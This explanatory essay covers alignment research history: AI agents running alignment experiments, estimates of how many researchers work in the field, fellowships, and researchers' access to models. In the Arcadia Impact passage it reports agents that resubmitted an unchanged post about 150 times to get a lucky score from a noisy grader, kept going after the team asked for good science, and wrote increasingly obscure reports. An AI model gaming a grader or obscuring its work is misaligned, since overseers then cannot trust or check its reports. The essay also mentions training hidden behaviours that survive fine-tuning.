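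People worked in much the same way as the agents. On deception, the best human idea and one of the agents' best methods both trained the model to give the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie. The human idea concentrated on questions where the model gave in to that pressure. The agents' method paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

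AI judges rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 out of 100 on sycophancy and 42 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the agents could test only ideas that a judge found surprising, the winners' ratings rose to 64 and 66. In the Petri audit, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. The ratings are weak evidence, since models may be poor judges of which ideas would surprise a researcher.

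Wen and colleagues call some of the April methods "alien". The one they give as an example keeps the half of the training data in which the teacher's labels best fit the strong model's own measure of similarity between examples. This method is unusual, but it resembles Lang and colleagues' explanation of why students correct their teachers' mistakes, which also depends on how similar examples are labelled. So far, the agents are better at choosing and combining known ideas than at proposing something as different as debate was in 2018. Many useful papers by people also choose and combine known ideas, including the 2017 work on learning from human preferences.

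### What people supplied

People chose the problems, the benchmarks and the rules, and the August results show that these choices mattered. When agents working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) had only one benchmark to improve, they closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, their method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

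The rule against refusing harmless requests also kept the agents from producing a model that looked much safer largely because it refused more. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the best permitted method scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues' program rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods the program rejected, 69 failed this check.

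Wen and colleagues conclude that the main shortage in alignment research is moving from ideas and labour to good tests. Both experiments fit this conclusion, though the choice of problems with a numerical score favours it.

The limiting factor for the April result was probably the lack of a capable enough agent. PGR had existed since December 2023, small open models were easy to get, and $18,000 is a modest sum for a laboratory. Leike and Sutskever had proposed automating alignment research in 2023, about three years before the result. Running older agents on the same task would show how capable an agent has to be.

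### Research without a reliable score

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has run teams of four to six Claude agents on its own problems, and describes three of these runs in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In the most successful run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later fine-tuning wouldn't remove it. They reached the top score almost at once, so they devised their own harder tests and then found a method that worked. When the team repeated the run, the agents did much the same. So agents can sometimes devise a better measure than the one people gave them.

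The agents did badly on the most open-ended task, collecting evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions and writing a blog post about it. A model graded each version. The agents found that the grades were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a lucky grade, and the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. They carried on even after the team asked them to do good science. The team also found that agents described their work in increasingly obscure language as a run went on, which made even sensible work hard to check.

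Clubic describes similar doubts among other researchers. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton helped write an August study in which agents failed to carry out open-ended research alone, dropping promising leads too early and ignoring outside feedback. The study covered only two papers written by agents.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, cite the April experiment as an example of early automation, in which people still set the targets and interpret the results. They expect a harder problem when agents help decide whether a new model is safe. Releasing a model to find out whether it is dangerous would be unsafe, so the decision has to combine many indirect tests.

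Suppose five studies each find that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues think studies are more likely to share mistakes when copies of one model do the research, because the copies have the same training. Running more copies would then add little independent evidence.

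## How many people worked on alignment, and who had access to the models

In both 2026 experiments, a few people directed agents that did most of the work. Every earlier advance depended on people doing the work themselves. About 30 people worked full-time on technical alignment in 2017, and at least 600 did by 2025. Most of that growth came after 2020, too late to explain the first advances. Even a good researcher also needed access to the right model to run an experiment.

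### Counting researchers

There is no register of alignment researchers, so most estimates start from a list of organisations. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese listed groups working to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He used staff pages, publications and questions to employees to estimate how many people at each group did technical safety research, counting two half-time researchers as one. His total was 277, with a range of 99 to 558. Eighty of the 277 were outside the listed groups, including independent researchers, graduate students and people in training programmes.

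McAleese also collected earlier guesses. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated that the technical field had about 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022. He later said those figures were off the top of his head and that his newer estimate was 300. A Vox article estimated about 50 for 2020.

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) combined three estimates of the size of the technical field. One used a public database of people and organisations (196), another added a share of academic research (580), and the last adjusted McAleese's count (267). Their geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a single high figure than an ordinary average, is 312. Including governance and strategy work, the total was about 400, and Hilton thought the true number was probably between 200 and 1,000. 80,000 Hours had previously estimated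 300, but Hilton attributed the increase to better estimation, not recruitment.

McAleese made a longer list for *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) and found 620 technical staff at 68 active organisations, and about 500 people in governance, policy and advocacy.

Company staff are especially hard to count. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, had searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The count covered security and users' mental health as well as alignment, and it included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. Even so, the first three companies called the estimate too low but wouldn't give their own figures.

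| Date | Estimate | Whom it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | Technical researchers | Todd's guess |
| 2020 | 50 | Technical researchers | Figure in Vox |
| 2022 | 277 | Technical researchers on existential risk | McAleese's list of organisations |
| January 2023 | About 300 | Technical researchers on existential risk | Hilton's three estimates combined |
| 2025 | 620 | Technical staff at safety organisations | McAleese's longer list |
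| March 2026 | 373 | Safety staff at four AI companies | Glass.ai's search, reported by Mint |

These figures aren't a consistent series. Some of the increase between 2022 and 2025 comes from groups that already existed in 2022 but weren't on the first list. The 2025 analysis also includes a growth curve going back to 2010, which seems to count each organisation at its present size from the year it began. Adding up the list that way gives 110 people in the field in 2017, nearly four times Todd's guess.

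The organisation lists probably miss many people too. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, is listed with 10 staff, but a researcher there replied that it had about 18. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, partly because McAleese's list leaves out organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety. That estimate includes people who work on risks other than misaligned AI.

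### Ways into the field

Some people join a company's safety team, which gives them colleagues, chips and models but also ties their work to the company's priorities. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research when it announced the Superalignment team, which later wrote the weak-to-strong paper. According to Mint, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and Sutskever and Leike left.

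Others start with a fellowship at MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. Some fellows then stay for another six months or more. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest programme so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. MATS reports that it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. Some of these people would have entered the field anyway.

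MATS contributed to the September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham was a participant, and Sharkey worked at Apollo Research, which MATS alumni had helped found. Outside grants paid for the work, so the team didn't need jobs at an AI company.

Research fellowships expect a total of 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But most fellows are junior, while organisations mainly lack senior people who can run a project and supervise others. Only a few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, which creates a similar bottleneck in funding. The field's output may therefore grow more slowly than the number of people trained.

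### Did growth come before the advances or after?

Human feedback came first, when the field was still small. The 2017 paper on Atari and simulated robots had six authors, equivalent to a fifth of the field if Todd's guess is about right. In 2020, when nine people at OpenAI got models to write good summaries, the field still had only about 50 people. It mattered a lot who the researchers were.

Much of the later growth followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Of the 70 entries on McAleese's 2025 list, 30 date from 2023 or later, with 243 of the 645 staff he lists. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, is the largest technical employer on the list, with 50 people. If RLHF contributed as much to ChatGPT's success as Habryka thinks, an alignment advance brought many of these people into the field.

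But ChatGPT can't account for all of the growth. Anthropic, Redwood Research, MATS and about 20 others on the list began in 2021 or 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. In 2022, McAleese gave three reasons to expect more growth, none of which depended on ChatGPT: funding from the effective altruism movement had increased, advancing AI would make the danger easier to imagine, and experiments would become more useful as AI systems came to resemble the first general AI.

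This earlier wave matters most for sparse autoencoders. Within about two years of their founding, Conjecture, MATS and Anthropic had each supplied people who worked on the method. OpenAI formed the team for weak-to-strong generalization in 2023, before the result but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject look urgent.

Research on debate shows the limits of adding researchers. The number of technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, but good evidence that debate training helps a capable language model came only in 2026. More researchers could test debate rules and improve the theory, but they couldn't make GPT-4 better at debating.

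### The people who wrote the papers

Counting the names on papers avoids having to decide who belongs to the field, but it doesn't show who contributed most. The last column below counts people who aren't listed on any earlier paper in the table.

| Paper | Authors | Where they worked | First appearance in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | OpenAI (3), DeepMind (3) | 6 |
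| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | 3 | OpenAI | 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 8 | OpenAI | 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 9 | OpenAI | 3 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | 20 | OpenAI | 15 |
| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | 31 | Anthropic | 28 |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | 51 | Anthropic | 22 |
| Direct preference optimization, May 2023 | 6 | Stanford University | 6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | 5 | EleutherAI, MATS, Apollo Research and others | 5 |
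| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | 24 | Anthropic | 15 |
| Burns and colleagues, December 2023 | 12 | OpenAI | 10 |

The table contains 115 people. Between 2018 and 2020, 12 of the 20 names on the papers had appeared before, so a small group was continuing its own work. In 2022, 65 new names appeared, but many of these people weren't new to alignment. John Schulman first appears in the table that year, but he had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* six years earlier. Among the 2017 names, at least Christiano, Amodei and Leike had already worked on safety.

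Others were new to alignment but hadn't chosen it as a career. Anthropic's long author lists include people who built its models and training software. An engineer who keeps a training run going may be essential to an alignment result without being an alignment researcher, so headcounts depend on who is included. McAleese estimated in 2022 that Anthropic had 15 alignment researchers, and 40 at most, but its Constitutional AI paper that December had 51 authors.

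Nine of the 11 papers came entirely from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which employed only 55 of the 277 technical researchers in McAleese's 2022 count. Good researchers may prefer to work there, and a famous company's papers get more attention. Access to models also explains part of the pattern. The two papers from outside these companies used models that anyone could download or train.

Direct preference optimization is the best example of newcomers succeeding quickly. None of its six authors had worked on the earlier papers, and the formula they started from had been public since 2019. If more people had been looking, someone might have found the method sooner.

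### Whether more researchers means faster progress

Nate Soares argues that alignment researchers don't "stack". He thinks progress depends on visionaries, people with a strong intuition about where a solution lies. They are rare, and there are so many possible directions that each new visionary tends to start a separate path. Colleagues and support staff can speed a visionary up only a little.

He illustrates this with a toy model in which every vision succeeds, but only after 30 years of study. If the first visionary began in 2005, the solution arrives in 2035, no matter how many others have started since.

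The result depends on every path being equally long. If a path could instead take anywhere from 10 to 50 years, with every length equally likely, and everyone started at once, one researcher would need an average of 30 years. The fastest of three would need an average of 20, and the fastest of nine would need 14. New visionaries would then save time even though nobody helps anybody else.

One reader replied to Soares that most directions probably lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which until someone tries them. If each direction had an independent 5% chance of working, trying ten would give a 40% chance of at least one success, and trying 50 would give 92%. Another reader compared researchers to search programs exploring a landscape, where each needs a minimum time to get anywhere, but adding more helps until they start covering the same ground.

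Both replies assume that newcomers explore new ground. Some critics of rapid growth think they don't. These critics argue that the number of research groups has grown very quickly while most of the agendas remain old ones, because large communities encourage people to conform. They also complain that newcomers take up the best researchers' time. Their worry about conformity is nearly the opposite of Soares's worry that each able newcomer will go off alone.

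In 2023, two groups published much the same result on sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other. Only a few dozen people worked in that part of the field, but it was already crowded enough for their work to overlap. The overlap was useful, though, because each result made the other more believable.

Publication counts can't settle the argument. McAleese used Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how many papers researchers write:

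number of people with x publications = C / xⁿ

where C is the number of people with one publication and n is a constant, which he set at 2.3 to fit six months of posts on an alignment forum. With C at 80, the rule gives 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. Doubling C doubles the total number of posts, but only because the formula assumes that new people will be as productive as the old ones.

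Price's law gives a more pessimistic estimate, that half of a field's output comes from the square root of the number of contributors. In a field of 400 people, 20 would produce half the output. Quadrupling the field to 1,600 would only double that group to 40. Neither rule measures whether the posts are useful.

The histories of the methods are better evidence, and they suggest that researchers can build on one another's experiments fairly well. People in different organisations corrected, reproduced and improved on one another's results with sparse autoencoders. They didn't need a shared vision, because they could run the same kind of experiment and see whether it worked.

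Soares's argument fits the theory of debate better. Irving was still working on it in 2025, seven years after the proposal. Other people joined him, but a problem like obfuscated arguments is hard to split among 50 researchers. Someone who thinks alignment ultimately needs this kind of theory should expect less from growth in the field than someone who thinks experiments will be enough.

### Three kinds of access

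The most limited kind of access is sending a model prompts and reading its answers, which companies sell to almost anyone. Fine-tuning requires more access, because the researcher has to change the model's parameters or pay the company to do it. Interpretability research requires seeing the model's internal activity, which outsiders can do only if the company publishes the parameters.

| Result | What the researchers had to do | Whether outsiders could do the same at the time |
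|---|---|---|
| Human feedback in games, 2017 | Train small networks from scratch | Yes |
| InstructGPT and Constitutional AI, 2022 | Fine-tune large language models with reinforcement learning | Not on GPT-3 or Anthropic's models |
| First sparse autoencoders, 2023 | Read the activity of a small model | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude, 2024 | Read the activity of a frontier model | No, though Gemma 2 was available |
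| Weak-to-strong generalization, 2023 | Fine-tune a weak and a strong model | Yes for the basic effect, no for the GPT-4 result |
| Debate between finished models, 2023 to 2026 | Collect the models' answers | Yes |
| Debate training on a Gemini model, 2026 | Train the model with reinforcement learning | No, except on open models |
| Alignment research by agents, 2026 | Pay for Claude and fine-tune small open models | Yes for the main experiments |

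Access mattered most in early 2022. When the InstructGPT paper came out in March, OpenAI had not published GPT-3's parameters, and outsiders who wanted to repeat the experiment had no open model of that size. Universities couldn't have solved this by hiring more alignment researchers. Later that year, Meta gave researchers OPT-175B, a model as large as GPT-3, on request, and the BigScience project published BLOOM, another model of that size. Llama 2 followed in 2023, in sizes that small groups could fine-tune. By the end of that year, outsiders had developed direct preference optimization and used it to train Zephyr.

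Open models can't replace access to a frontier model when the result is about that model. For instance, EleutherAI could reproduce the basic weak-to-strong effect on open models, but not OpenAI's result with GPT-4.

### Outside access in 2026

Outside researchers have much better models to work with than they did in 2022. Elasky and colleagues used two open models as debaters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. They also used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through those companies' paid services. The Arcadia Impact team could also run its own teams of Claude agents. For interpretability, outside researchers have Google's Gemma 3 models and the tools released with them.

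Paying customers still can't see the internal activity of Claude or GPT, or study the versions that existed before safety training. Some of the most relevant experiments need that access. For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 could improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which nobody outside the company had. Outsiders also can't repeat Anthropic's failed attempt to apply the April agents' method to Claude Sonnet 4, because it used the company's own training system.

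Companies also disclose little about how they build their models. Mint cites a Stanford study from late 2025 suggesting that they have become more secretive. This makes it harder to tell whether a result on an open model would hold for a commercial one, since the two may differ in ways only the company knows.

Fellowships let newcomers learn from people who work on frontier models without first being hired by the companies that build them. MATS, for example, connects fellows with Anthropic's Alignment Science team and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as with independent groups such as Redwood Research. But having a mentor at Anthropic doesn't guarantee access to its unreleased models, and the company decides which experiments to allow.
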